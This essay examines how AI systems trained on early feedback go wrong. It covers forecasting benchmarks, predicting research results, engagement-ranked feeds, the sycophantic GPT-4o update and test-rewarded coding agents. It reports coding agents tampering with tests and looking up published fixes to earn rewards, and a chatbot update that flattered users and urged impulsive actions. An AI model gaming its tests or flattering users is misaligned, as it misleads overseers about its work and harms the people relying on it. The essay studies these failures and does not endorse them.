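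Harms that accumulate slowly can also be predictable over long horizons. Steady chemistry damaged the ozone layer, and a system with better scientific knowledge could have predicted the damage decades ahead. Barak and Edelman's limit does not protect against effects of this kind, which are the ones a capable generator is most likely to predict when its evaluator doesn't.

### How AI forecasters compare

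If the evaluator's foresight is the problem, a better forecaster might help, and AI systems have become very good forecasters. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) tests people and AI systems on questions about future events. Some questions concern published data, such as share prices, and others come from prediction sites. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). By July 2026, entries from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. An earlier trend line, in its *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, had projected parity in November.

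The main objection is that the institute last collected superforecasters' answers in 2024 and adjusts statistically for the difference in questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems are being compared with old forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the objection is fair, and a contest with current human opponents largely answers it. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a match between ten professional forecasters from Metaculus and a team of the ten best bots. On a scale where 0 is a tie, the bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026, which is practically a tie. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

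Parity on ForecastBench is less impressive on questions from prediction sites, because the entrants see the current market price. Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that 442 entrants had scored worse than that price as of 11 August, and that neither the superforecasters nor any entrant had beaten it by more than luck could explain.

All these results concern the near future. Cassi's leading entry is dated 10 May 2026, so its August score could cover only questions that resolved within about three months. A live ten-year test of a 2026 system can't finish before 2036. Researchers can ask a model about past events instead, but it may have read about the outcome during training or may find it while searching. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of such comparisons, cites this problem as a reason to distrust claims of parity based on past events. Developers also improve forecasting systems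 by checking forecasts against outcomes, which arrive quickly only for short-horizon questions, so training a forecaster involves the same delay as training a planner.

Matching the best human forecasters may not be enough either. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions about AI itself. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In March 2025, Todd estimated what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026 if existing trends continued, and those estimates were also too low.

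Forecasts for 2025 alone were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviewed a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%; the result was 40.7%. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the result 72.6%, and on the hacking test Cybench the forecast was 20 points too low. The larger misses were all underestimates, so averaging more people's answers would not have removed them.

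### What forecasting error costs an evaluator

A simple model shows how much these errors matter when someone uses forecasts to choose between plans. Suppose a generator proposes 100 plans whose true values are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The evaluator's estimate of each plan is its true value plus a random error with standard deviation s, and the evaluator picks the plan with the highest estimate.

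The highest of 100 normally distributed numbers lies, on average, 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The estimates have a standard deviation of √(1 + s²), so the chosen plan's estimated value averages 2.51 × √(1 + s²). On average, only 1 / (1 + s²) of that lead is real, and the rest is error. The chosen plan's true value therefore averages 2.51 / √(1 + s²).

| Error (s) | Pairs of plans ranked correctly | How good the winner looks | How good it is |
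|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 2.51 | 2.51 |
| 1 | 75% | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 3 | 60% | 7.93 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 53% | 25.2 | 0.25 |

The 25-year forecasts give a rough idea of which rows of the table are realistic. An evaluator with an error of 1 removes half the variance in outcomes, about as much as the nuclear specialists did. One with an error of 3 removes a tenth, close to what all the forecasters managed on borders. On Bernard's central estimate, forecasts of a programme's effects 20 years ahead would do better than either of these evaluators, with a gain of about 2.17.

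A poor evaluator is still well worth having. Choosing at random gains nothing on average, while an evaluator who ranks only 60% of pairs correctly gains 0.79. This supports the optimists, as long as the errors are random and not a shared bias.

Generating more plans is a poor substitute for accurate forecasting. An evaluator with an error of 3 would need to choose from tens of millions of plans to do as well as one with an error of 1 choosing from 100. The less accurate evaluator would also greatly overestimate the chosen plan, which is a problem for anyone who has to decide whether to go ahead at all.

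Comparing plans can be easier than forecasting the world, because some mistakes cancel out. An evaluator who wrongly expects a recession may mark down all 100 plans equally and still rank them correctly. But plans for the same job are often similar, and an evaluator's errors can easily hide small differences between them. If the plans' true values had a standard deviation of only 0.2, and the evaluator's errors had a standard deviation of 1, choosing the best-looking plan would gain about 0.1 over the average plan, while a perfect judge would gain 0.5.

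## How well people and models rank proposals before they are tried

Choosing between plans requires a different kind of forecast than predicting an election does. In *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects*, a funding request on the website Manifund, Bernard distinguishes "state" forecasts, of what the world will look like, from "impact" forecasts, of the difference an action makes compared with not taking it. The AI systems that now match the best human forecasters have mostly shown their skill on state forecasts. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists remaining challenges, the first of which is conditional questions, about what will follow if some event happens.

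An evaluator that rates one proposal above another is forecasting their impact. Checking the rating requires carrying out the proposals, which is expensive. Most studies that do this test research ideas or small changes to people's behaviour, because these produce results quickly.

### Research ideas before and after the experiment

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) reports the most direct test. In an earlier study, experts had rated ideas for research on prompting language models, some written by researchers and others by an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Si and colleagues then recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each of them one idea to carry out. Nineteen received a human idea and 24 received an AI-generated one. They had three months to do the research and write a short paper, and spent 103 hours on average. They could change details such as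 the dataset but not the method. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers and code without knowing where the ideas came from.

| Average rating (1 to 10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

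The AI ideas lost their lead on every measure and finished behind, although with only 43 projects that reversal could be chance. Their ratings fell by much more than the final gap, and that fall is statistically significant. Foresight feedback had put them 1.2 points ahead on effectiveness. A developer who used those ratings as a reward would have trained for an advantage that disappeared when people ran the experiments.

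The reviewers' comments suggest why. Many reviewers of the original proposals wrote that an idea would deserve publication if the experiments succeeded, and scored it on that assumption instead of predicting the results. Reviewers of the finished papers could see whether the method worked, and they noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements that the first group had overlooked. Some AI proposals had also promised impressive but expensive studies, such as asking native speakers to judge the output. The people carrying out six of the AI ideas replaced human judges with automatic scoring, but leaving those six out barely changes the result.

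The early ratings were also poor at separating good ideas from bad ones within each group. The correlation between early and late effectiveness ratings was 0.17 for AI ideas and 0.02 for human ideas, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. On these figures, picking the highest-rated AI idea would have been little better than picking one at random. But the samples are so small that true correlations of around 0.5 remain possible. The late ratings are also opinions, and disagreement among reviewers would lower the correlation even if the early ratings were good.

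*IdeaScientist* (2026) points out that the result of carrying out an idea depends on the researcher's skill as well as the idea. Random assignment makes differences in skill an unlikely explanation for the AI ideas' larger fall. Reviewers also rated both groups of projects almost equally faithful to the original ideas. But a bad result for any single idea may only mean that the researcher carried it out poorly.

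### Predicting which method wins

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) scored predictions against test results instead of reviewers' opinions. They took pairs of competing methods from published AI papers and asked which had won on more benchmarks, the field's standard tests. On 45 pairs about language models, panels of five experts voted for the right method 48.9% of the time, no better than chance. They often favored mathematically complicated ideas that did not work. The experts spent only about nine minutes on each pair, but most had published on the topic.

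An AI system did better. Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the results of 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it a tool for finding related papers. It chose correctly on 64.4% of the experts' pairs and 77% of a full set of 1,585. Without that training, GPT-4.1 scored about 52%, and other leading models of the time did about as well. Each model was asked about each pair twice, with the two ideas in a different order, and inconsistent answers counted as wrong, so a model that guessed at random each time would have scored about 25%. Wen and colleagues' description of the untrained models' results as random guessing is therefore probably too harsh.

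Always choosing the newer idea might also score well on published papers, without any understanding of either idea, because researchers usually publish new methods that beat old ones. Wen and colleagues checked for this and found that their system was about as accurate when the older idea had won. Their test on unpublished ideas is less convincing, because the system got 21 of 33 pairs right and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve.

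Models have improved since then, and the newest study tests whether they can predict how much each idea will help as well as which is better. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had three models propose and carry out 288 changes to programs for eight prediction tasks, such as identifying dog breeds from photographs. Five models then read each proposal and its code and predicted the new score. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction of the score change right 82% of the time, and its predictions shared 49% of their variance with the actual results. For the weakest, Kimi K3, the figures were 69% and 13%.

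In the earlier model of choosing the best of 100 plans, Opus 5.5 would be close to the evaluator with an error of 1. Its top choice should achieve about 70% of the best idea's gain over the average idea, and Kimi K3's about 36%. By this measure, adding an evaluator improves considerably on the generator alone. The generators often misjudged their own ideas, and many changes moved the score in the opposite direction from the one intended.

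Bansal and colleagues asked the generators to make the score *worse* in half the cases, so that the results would cover a wide range. Serious attempts to improve a program would probably be harder for an evaluator to tell apart. Accuracy also varied greatly by task. GPT-6 Astra's predictions shared 81% of their variance with the results on one task and 2% on another, so a good average is weak evidence that an evaluator can be trusted on a new kind of problem.

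The same models generated and evaluated the ideas, which allowed a check for favouritism. Models were no more optimistic about their own ideas than other models were about the same ideas, which is reassuring for anyone who wants an AI system to judge a copy of itself. However, the check compares models only with one another, so it would miss a mistake that all five make.

Some better-known results come from an easier task. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) tested models against 171 neuroscientists. The models scored 81.4% and the neuroscientists 63.4%, according to The Decoder's *LLMs can outperform neuroscientists at predicting research outcomes*. But as Wen and colleagues explain, the models had to tell a real summary of a study from a copy with altered results. Both versions describe the same experiment,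 so a good score shows that a model can recognise a plausible finding, not that it could have chosen the better of two experiments.

### Policies and nudges

Outside AI research, the closest equivalent is the *megastudy*, a massive field experiment that tests many treatments at once on the same measured outcome (Duckworth and Milkman, 2022, *A guide to megastudies*). One megastudy tried 53 ways of getting members of an American gym chain to exercise more. It had 61,293 participants, according to the summary of earlier megastudies in *A Crowdsourced Megastudy of 12 Digital Single-Session Interventions for Depression*. The most successful programme, a small reward for coming back after a missed workout, raised weekly visits by up to 27%.

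The researchers also asked 90 people from behavioural science companies to predict how much each programme would increase visits over its four weeks. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (Bowen, 2022) combined their forecasts with those from four other studies, covering 640 behavioural scientists in all. The scientists predicted no better than simple rules such as "the programme will have no effect", and often did worse.

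Doing worse than the "no effect" rule does not show that the experts' forecasts were useless. The rule gives all 53 programmes the same score, so it can have small errors but cannot help anyone choose between them. An expert who overrated every programme by the same amount could have larger errors and still pick the best one. Bowen found that the real forecasts were noisy as well as too optimistic, so the experts' rankings were certainly not perfect.

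*Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) supports the more favourable reading with a larger collection of 53,298 forecasts covering 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. People overestimated effects on average, but their average forecast was a good guide to which effects would be larger. Averaging removes some individual errors, and a prediction market can pool judgments in a similar way. The best forecasters were harder to identify in advance. Experts in the relevant field were no more accurate than other academics, and more confident people tended to be less accurate.

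GPT-4 could already predict experimental results about as well as groups of people. *Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) found a correlation of 0.89 between GPT-4's forecasts and the measured effects in one large experiment about emotions and gender, against 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts. The correlation for GPT-3.5, its predecessor, was only 0.07. In *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (2026), Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues asked GPT-4 to answer as various Americans might in 70 survey experiments, and compared the simulated answers with real ones. GPT-4 was about as accurate as pooled human forecasts, and it overestimated effects as people do. Its correlations were lower on 15 megastudies, but comparable to those of pooled experts.

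The best recent models also clearly beat simple rules. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the published plans of economics studies whose results appeared after the models' training data ended. On 862 effects from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra had a mean squared error of 0.021, with effects measured in standard deviations. Always predicting no effect gave an error of 0.040, and predicting the average effect from the other papers gave 0.035. Five of the six models also estimated their uncertainty fairly well, with 80% ranges that contained the result between 75% and 83% of the time.

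An evaluator could use those ranges to decide which proposals need a trial before anyone adopts them. But Vivalt warns that studies with detailed public plans may be the easiest to predict. A detailed plan for a randomised trial also states exactly what the researchers will do and measure, which few business or government plans do.

### When the outcome takes years

Nearly all of this evidence concerns outcomes that arrive within months. A survey experiment usually measures what people answer a few minutes after reading something, the gym study measured four weeks of visits, and Si's researchers had three months. A benchmark score is also an early result. A method that scores best on three benchmarks may still prove too fragile to use, and none of the AI research studies followed ideas far enough to show whether this happened.

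Bernard's *Forecasting Long-Run Causal Effects* is one of the few studies to test forecasts of late effects as well as early ones. Bernard asked 511 people to forecast both for seven randomised trials, each with results from at least five years after the programme. In a report on Manifund, Bernard wrote that experienced forecasters and academics both beat members of the public on early and late effects, but all three groups were overconfident. Neither the forecasters nor the academics consistently beat a set of simple benchmarks. Giving people forecasting advice or details of the programme did not measurably improve their forecasts.

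Vivalt's results suggest that a current AI model might beat those benchmarks. But developers could not train it for the task the way Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1, because nobody has 6,000 comparisons between ten-year plans whose outcomes are known. A few old plans do have known outcomes, but conditions may have changed too much since then for their lessons to apply.

Nobody had trained the generators in these studies against the evaluators' scores, and doing so would make the evaluators' job even harder. Si and colleagues and Wen and colleagues both suggest using outcome predictors as rewards for systems that generate ideas, which would teach those systems to produce whatever the predictor overrates. In machine learning, researchers can test some of the highest-scoring ideas, find the predictor's mistake within weeks and retrain it. With ten-year plans, the generator could exploit the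 same mistake for a decade before the first results came in.

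## Feeds and chat assistants trained on immediate reactions

For more than a decade, social media companies have trained their feeds on what people do in the seconds after a post appears, although the post may also affect how those people sleep that night or what they believe a year later. Chat assistants trained on users' ratings have the same problem, because users rate a response before some of its consequences occur.

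### How a feed learns

In a feed, the generator is the ranking system, and the evaluator is the user, who usually isn't trying to evaluate anything. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes the ranking system of one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has over 400 million daily users. When someone opens the app, the software narrows billions of videos to a few million candidates. For each candidate, it predicts how long the user will watch and whether they will like or share it. It weights these predictions according to the platform's business goals, adds them up to give each video a score, and sends the 10 to 20 highest-scoring videos to the user's phone. The user's reactions become new training data, in some systems within minutes.

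Suppose a feed gives each video one point for every ten seconds the user is likely to watch, plus 5 points times the chance of a like and 10 points times the chance of a share. A cooking lesson with 30 seconds of expected viewing, a 10% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a share scores 3.7. A furious argument with 40 seconds of expected viewing, a 4% chance of a like and a 5% chance of a share scores 4.7. The feed shows the argument first, even if most viewers would later wish they had seen the cooking lesson.

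The typical user's feed contains about 400 videos a day, and the system can learn something from the reaction to each. But these reactions don't show whether the viewer was tired the next morning or formed a habit they dislike. Some are also misleading, because most systems log a click as a success even when the person turns out not to want what they clicked on. In *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) surveyed 6,644 people and then another 3,864, and found that people often keep watching something after realising they don't want it.

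Many of these consequences are easy to foresee. Watching videos until 3 a.m. will predictably lead to a bad morning, and the viewer could report it the next day. The evaluation advantage still holds in such cases, but the system never collects the evaluation. Other effects would be hard to judge even if it did, such as how years of use affect a teenager, or how people change what they post when the feed rewards anger.

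### When people choose what they don't want

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a feed to a party host with a bowl of potato chips. A guest empties the bowl without thinking, and the host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills it. The guest may have hoped the host would take the bowl away.

In their model, each user has a considered side and an impulsive side. While the considered side is interested, each item is worth v to the user, and it takes up time that would be worth W elsewhere. After each item, there is a probability q that the considered side is still interested. Once it has had enough, the user would like to leave, but the impulsive side carries on to another item with probability p each time. The average session and its net value to the user are then:

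- items viewed = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)
- value to the user = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

If the value would be negative, the user doesn't open the app at all. With v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.9, the considered side wants ten items on average and gains 0.5 from each. The platform can then make its content more compulsive by raising p:

| Chance that impulse continues the session (p) | Items viewed | Value to the user |
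|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 (5/6) | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (user quits) | 0 |

Viewing rises steadily until the user suddenly leaves, and it is highest at the setting where the user gains nothing. The platform could also have reached 14 items by leaving p at 0 and making its content interesting for longer, with q at about 0.93. That session would be worth 7 to the user instead of 1, but the platform can't distinguish the two sessions by length alone.

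More compulsive content may also be more enjoyable, so some compulsion can be good for the user. If each item's value rises to 1.5 + 0.5p, the user does best when p is about 0.55 and a session is worth 6.5. A platform that maximises viewing would push p to about 0.9, where sessions last 19.5 items and are again worth nothing. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform wants to make users happy. It fails because it assumes that users' behaviour reveals their preferences, so removing the profit motive would not be enough to fix the problem.

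The model generously assumes that people know exactly how little self-control they have. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song paid people to use social media less for a while, and their use stayed lower after the payments ended, which suggests that it is partly a habit. People also cut their use substantially when they could set limits on their future screen time. The economists estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, and found that people were partly unaware of those problems. In the last row of the table, a user who did not foresee their lack of self-control would not quit. The platform would record its best result yet, but the user would watch 19 items and end up 4 worse off.

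In an earlier experiment, *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott and other colleagues paid people to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. On average, participants reported slightly greater well-being, knew less about the news, and used Facebook less afterwards. The gain was small enough to cast doubt on the most dramatic claims about harm, but if participants had been making good choices about Facebook, they should have been worse off without it.

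### Experiments on ranked feeds

Deactivating an account removes the whole platform, including friends, so it can't isolate the effect of ranking. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested ranking directly. For each of 806 Twitter users, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order.

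Users wanted the tweets the algorithm chose only slightly more, by 0.06 standard deviations, and wanted the political ones less, by 0.18. The algorithm selected tweets that expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards political opponents, by 0.24. After reading them, users felt worse about their opponents. Yet Twitter's own tests had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so it was succeeding by the measure it was trained on.

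An obvious fix is to rank by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by selecting the ten tweets each user had rated highest from about twenty. The selected tweets expressed more happiness and less anger than those Twitter's ranking chose, but fewer came from the other political side, and they contained about as much hostility towards that side. Users' feelings about their opponents were not significantly better than with Twitter's ranking. A larger pool of tweets might have given better results. But users also rated each tweet right after reading it, so their ratings were more considered than clicks but no better informed about later effects.

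The best studies of lasting political effects mostly found none. In an experiment published in 2023, Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to give some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of a ranked one around the 2020 US election. According to Milli and colleagues, the change had no significant effect on users' hostility towards political opponents after up to three months. In a companion experiment, removing reshared posts had no detectable effect on beliefs or opinions.

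These results are strong evidence against the simple claim that a ranked feed steadily makes its reader more hateful. We can conclude less from them about politics as a whole, because the experiments changed only some people's feeds. If politicians and journalists learn from ranking to write angrier posts, people with chronological feeds read those posts too, so comparing the two groups won't reveal the effect. Testing for it would require changing the feed for an entire country or community, probably for years.

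A feed can also learn from attempts to correct it. In the experiment that Luo and colleagues report, the Chinese platform tried to reduce late-night use in spring 2022 with short videos in which 28 celebrities told viewers to go to sleep. For a randomly chosen 10% of users, the platform raised these videos' scores between 1 and 5 a.m. until one had appeared in the user's feed. During the campaign week, these users' late-night use rose by 14.75% compared with the control group, and their total use by 2.18%. Their use stayed higher for several weeks after the campaign ended.

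Luo and colleagues explain that the system had been showing some users too little celebrity content, and that it showed them more once the reminders revealed they liked it. This fits the increase in related videos in users' feeds afterwards. But only 18% of the treatment group received a reminder, so the average increase must come from much larger changes among a minority, which is a lot to attribute to one short video. Luo and colleagues also describe the change as a better match between users and content. That may be right, but people watching more celebrity videos at 3 a.m. is also what the model of the two-sided user predicts for content that is harder to put down.

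### Asking whether people will come back

Many platforms now try to look further ahead than the next click. In *Retentive Relevance*, a 2026 study at Meta, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues asked users whether they intended to return to the platform for content like the item they had just seen. The answers predicted next-day return better than clicks, likes or other survey questions did. Because most users never answer surveys, the researchers trained a model to predict the answers and used its predictions to adjust the ranking. In a 14-day trial, engagement, retention and content quality all improved.

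Zou and colleagues changed a video platform's ranking system to treat unwanted viewing differently from interest. This wasted less of users' time and also helped the business, raising next-day retention by up to 0.67%.

But retention is still a business measure. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), a study of Pinterest users, calls it a critical objective because sustained engagement typically brings more growth and revenue than short-term interactions. It is also a crude measure of users' welfare. In the model above, the user comes back whenever a visit is worth more than zero, so retention can't distinguish a visit worth 5 from one worth 1. If people come back out of habit, it can't even rule out a visit worth −4. The next day is also early to measure a surrogate (a stand-in for a later outcome) when that outcome is a teenager's mental health.

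The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) recommends relying more on what people say they want, and using outside surveys of regret and lost self-control to check whether a platform is delivering it. This would identify users who keep returning but wish they didn't. However, few people use the available controls or answer surveys, so a platform has to guess everyone else's preferences. Surveys of regret also miss harms that users don't notice and harms to other people.

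### The flattering update to GPT-4o

Chat assistants collect immediate reactions too, such as the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that ChatGPT users can give an answer. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that had been trained with these ratings as an additional reward. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

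OpenAI had several chances to notice the model's sycophancy before releasing it. Its automated tests looked good, but none measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the results from the tests and the user trial. It later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI finished the release on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it had seen that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. It thinks that several changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs ratings probably made the shift larger. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully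 considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

A thumbs-down often points to a real mistake, such as code that doesn't run, and OpenAI would lose useful information by ignoring it. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, called it risky to include thumbs-up data at all, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. That seems too strict as a general rule, but the ratings are least trustworthy when the user enjoys an answer that is bad for them.

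It is encouraging that the flattery was visible in the text, so OpenAI didn't have to wait for anyone to quit a job or stop taking medication on the model's advice. Before the release, a few experienced people had sensed a problem that didn't show up in the aggregate ratings, so foresight feedback was more accurate than a large number of immediate reactions. But the update was crude enough for users to notice within days, and a model that agreed with people only slightly too often could get the same high ratings for years.

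Experiments suggest that people rate such a model highly. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues had people discuss personal conflicts with chatbots. Those who talked to a sycophantic chatbot became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better and were more willing to use it again. Training on their ratings or return visits would therefore have made the advice worse.

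Longer trials are rarer and harder to interpret. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks, randomly assigned to text or one of two voices and to different kinds of conversation. Voice at first seemed to leave people less lonely and less dependent than text did, but this advantage shrank among the heaviest users. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and they socialised less with other people.

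Chatbot use may not have caused this last result. Participants chose how much to use the chatbot, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one was better or worse than not using one. Four weeks is also a short time for someone to become isolated. A developer who wants to reward an assistant for its effect on users' lives would need much longer trials, and would probably have replaced the model several times before they ended.

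### Correction through the courts

OpenAI withdrew its update within days, but pressure on social media companies over harm to young users has taken years to produce large changes. In 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta knew Instagram could harm teenagers' mental health. Dozens of US states investigated, and 29 of them sued in 2023. In August 2026, shortly after the trial began, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion over ten years to settle the claims of 47 states (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). A federal judge then approved the deal (Law360), by which time someone who was 13 when the first articles appeared was 18.

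Private lawsuits have moved at a similar pace. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury ordered Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, to pay $6 million to a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. The jury assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube, though CBS News reported that the jurors were not unanimous. The judge refused to overturn the verdict, and Meta appealed in July, the Associated Press reported. Another trial was due to open in Los Angeles in early November, but Snap, Meta, TikTok and YouTube settled with the two teenage plaintiffs on confidential terms (Bansal, 2026, *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?*), while other cases continue.

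Litigation is slow feedback and hard to learn from. A settlement doesn't establish that the feeds caused the harm, and other companies can learn little from confidential terms about which designs to avoid. A jury can decide that a platform injured one person, but it can't work out which of the hundreds of thousands of videos she saw were responsible, so a ranking model can't be trained on the verdict. The cost may also be too small to change much by itself. Spread over ten years, $17 billion is $1.7 billion a year, less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue.

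The design changes in the states' settlement may matter more than the money. Meta agreed to daily time limits and enforced pauses for children, no push notifications during school hours, and limits on features such as "like" counts. These rules restrict the feed directly, so they don't depend on the ranking system learning what is good for a 14-year-old. Earlier, gentler measures seem to have achieved little. According to OPB's *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (2026), the states said very few teenagers used "Take a Break", a feature that encouraged them to close Instagram.

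Meta has reason to worry about losing users to less restrictive rivals, and about 30% of the money depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar limits and together paying the same amount. An independent auditor will assess whether the new features work. If the auditor measures sleep and well-being as well as compliance, Meta will get information about its young users that it could not have got from clicks.

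## Coding agents rewarded before the code has to be maintained

Coding agents are AI systems that read, edit and run code by themselves. Developers usually reward them as soon as the code passes its tests, but programmers may have to modify that code for years. These agents are an unusually good case for studying feedback that comes too early, because researchers can request the same change to two versions of a program and see how often it succeeds in each. They can't compare how the same teenager would turn out with two different feeds.

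### How tests become a reward

The Qwen Team, which builds Alibaba's language models, describes a common way to train coding agents in *The Verification Horizon* (2026). It starts with a repair that programmers made to a project on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Software separates the repair from the tests that came with it and restores the project to its earlier, faulty state. The agent receives a description of the problem and a sandbox, an isolated copy of the project in which it can read files, run commands and edit code. When the agent stops, a script runs the tests. The agent receives a reward of 1 if they pass and 0 if they don't, and the episode ends.

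Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeLift*, call this all-or-nothing reward a standard recipe, but point out that it treats a nearly correct patch (a set of edits) like a useless one. Rewarding the share of tests passed is also flawed, because one feature may have a hundred trivial tests and another a single demanding one. Their method gives more weight to tests that few attempts pass. The resulting reward measures in more detail what works today, but not what will happen when someone changes the code.

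Agents can also cheat before the episode ends. The Qwen Team caught them looking up the published fix and tampering with the tests. Filtering out bad tasks and monitoring the agents' behaviour cut the share of tasks solved by cheating from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the share solved honestly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. This is ordinary reward hacking, and an evaluator can find evidence of it in the agent's command log. Poorly structured code, by contrast, has not yet caused any problems when the evaluator gives feedback.

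Tests check what a program does, not how its code is organised. A patch can pass all of them while repeating the same logic in several files or making the next feature much harder to add. Suppose the hospital from the earlier examples wants text-message reminders for ten types of appointment. One agent writes a single function that sends a message and calls it from ten places. Another pastes the sending code into all ten places. Patients get the right messages either way, so both patches pass the same tests and earn a reward of 1.

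A year later, the hospital wants to email patients who prefer email. This takes 20 new lines wherever the program sends a message, so 20 lines in the first version and 200 in the second. If the programmer misses one of the ten copies, some patients won't get their emails. The reward did not favour the first patch, and if pasting took fewer steps and the developers penalised long runs, it favoured the second.

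An experienced reviewer would notice ten copies of the same code, so this outcome is predictable even though it comes late. Other design choices are harder to judge. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that searches Python code. An agent that built everything around Python will have to rewrite much of the program if users later want it to handle JavaScript, C++, Go, Rust and Java, but the simpler design was the better one if they never ask for this.

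### The same change on two versions of the code

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, held the later change fixed and varied who had written the earlier code. They took 1,377 tasks from four benchmarks, deleted the contents of the relevant functions and asked an agent to rewrite them. They kept a rewrite only if it passed the project's existing tests and hadn't accidentally solved the next task. The agent then attempted that next task twice, once on the original human code and once on its own.

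Agents did worse on agent-written code than on human-written code in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest drop was 13.1 percentage points, from 45.2% to 32.0%, for GLM 4.7 on a benchmark of professional software. The largest gain, 6.2 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, was one extra success on a set of only 16 tasks. *Do AI Agents Write Less Maintainable Code Than Human Developers?*, in its version for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, reported that agent code "consistently" led to more failures. "Consistently" is a little too strong, but across all runs in which only one version of the code led to success, it was the human version 64% of the time.

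Standard measures of the first patch's length and complexity did not predict these failures. But when the agent had changed how the code handled errors or bad input, for example by returning an empty value where the human version raised an error, the odds that only the human version succeeded were 1.83 times as high. This may exaggerate the gap somewhat, because programmers wrote the tests for the next task with the human version in mind, and an equally reasonable way of handling an error could count as a failure.

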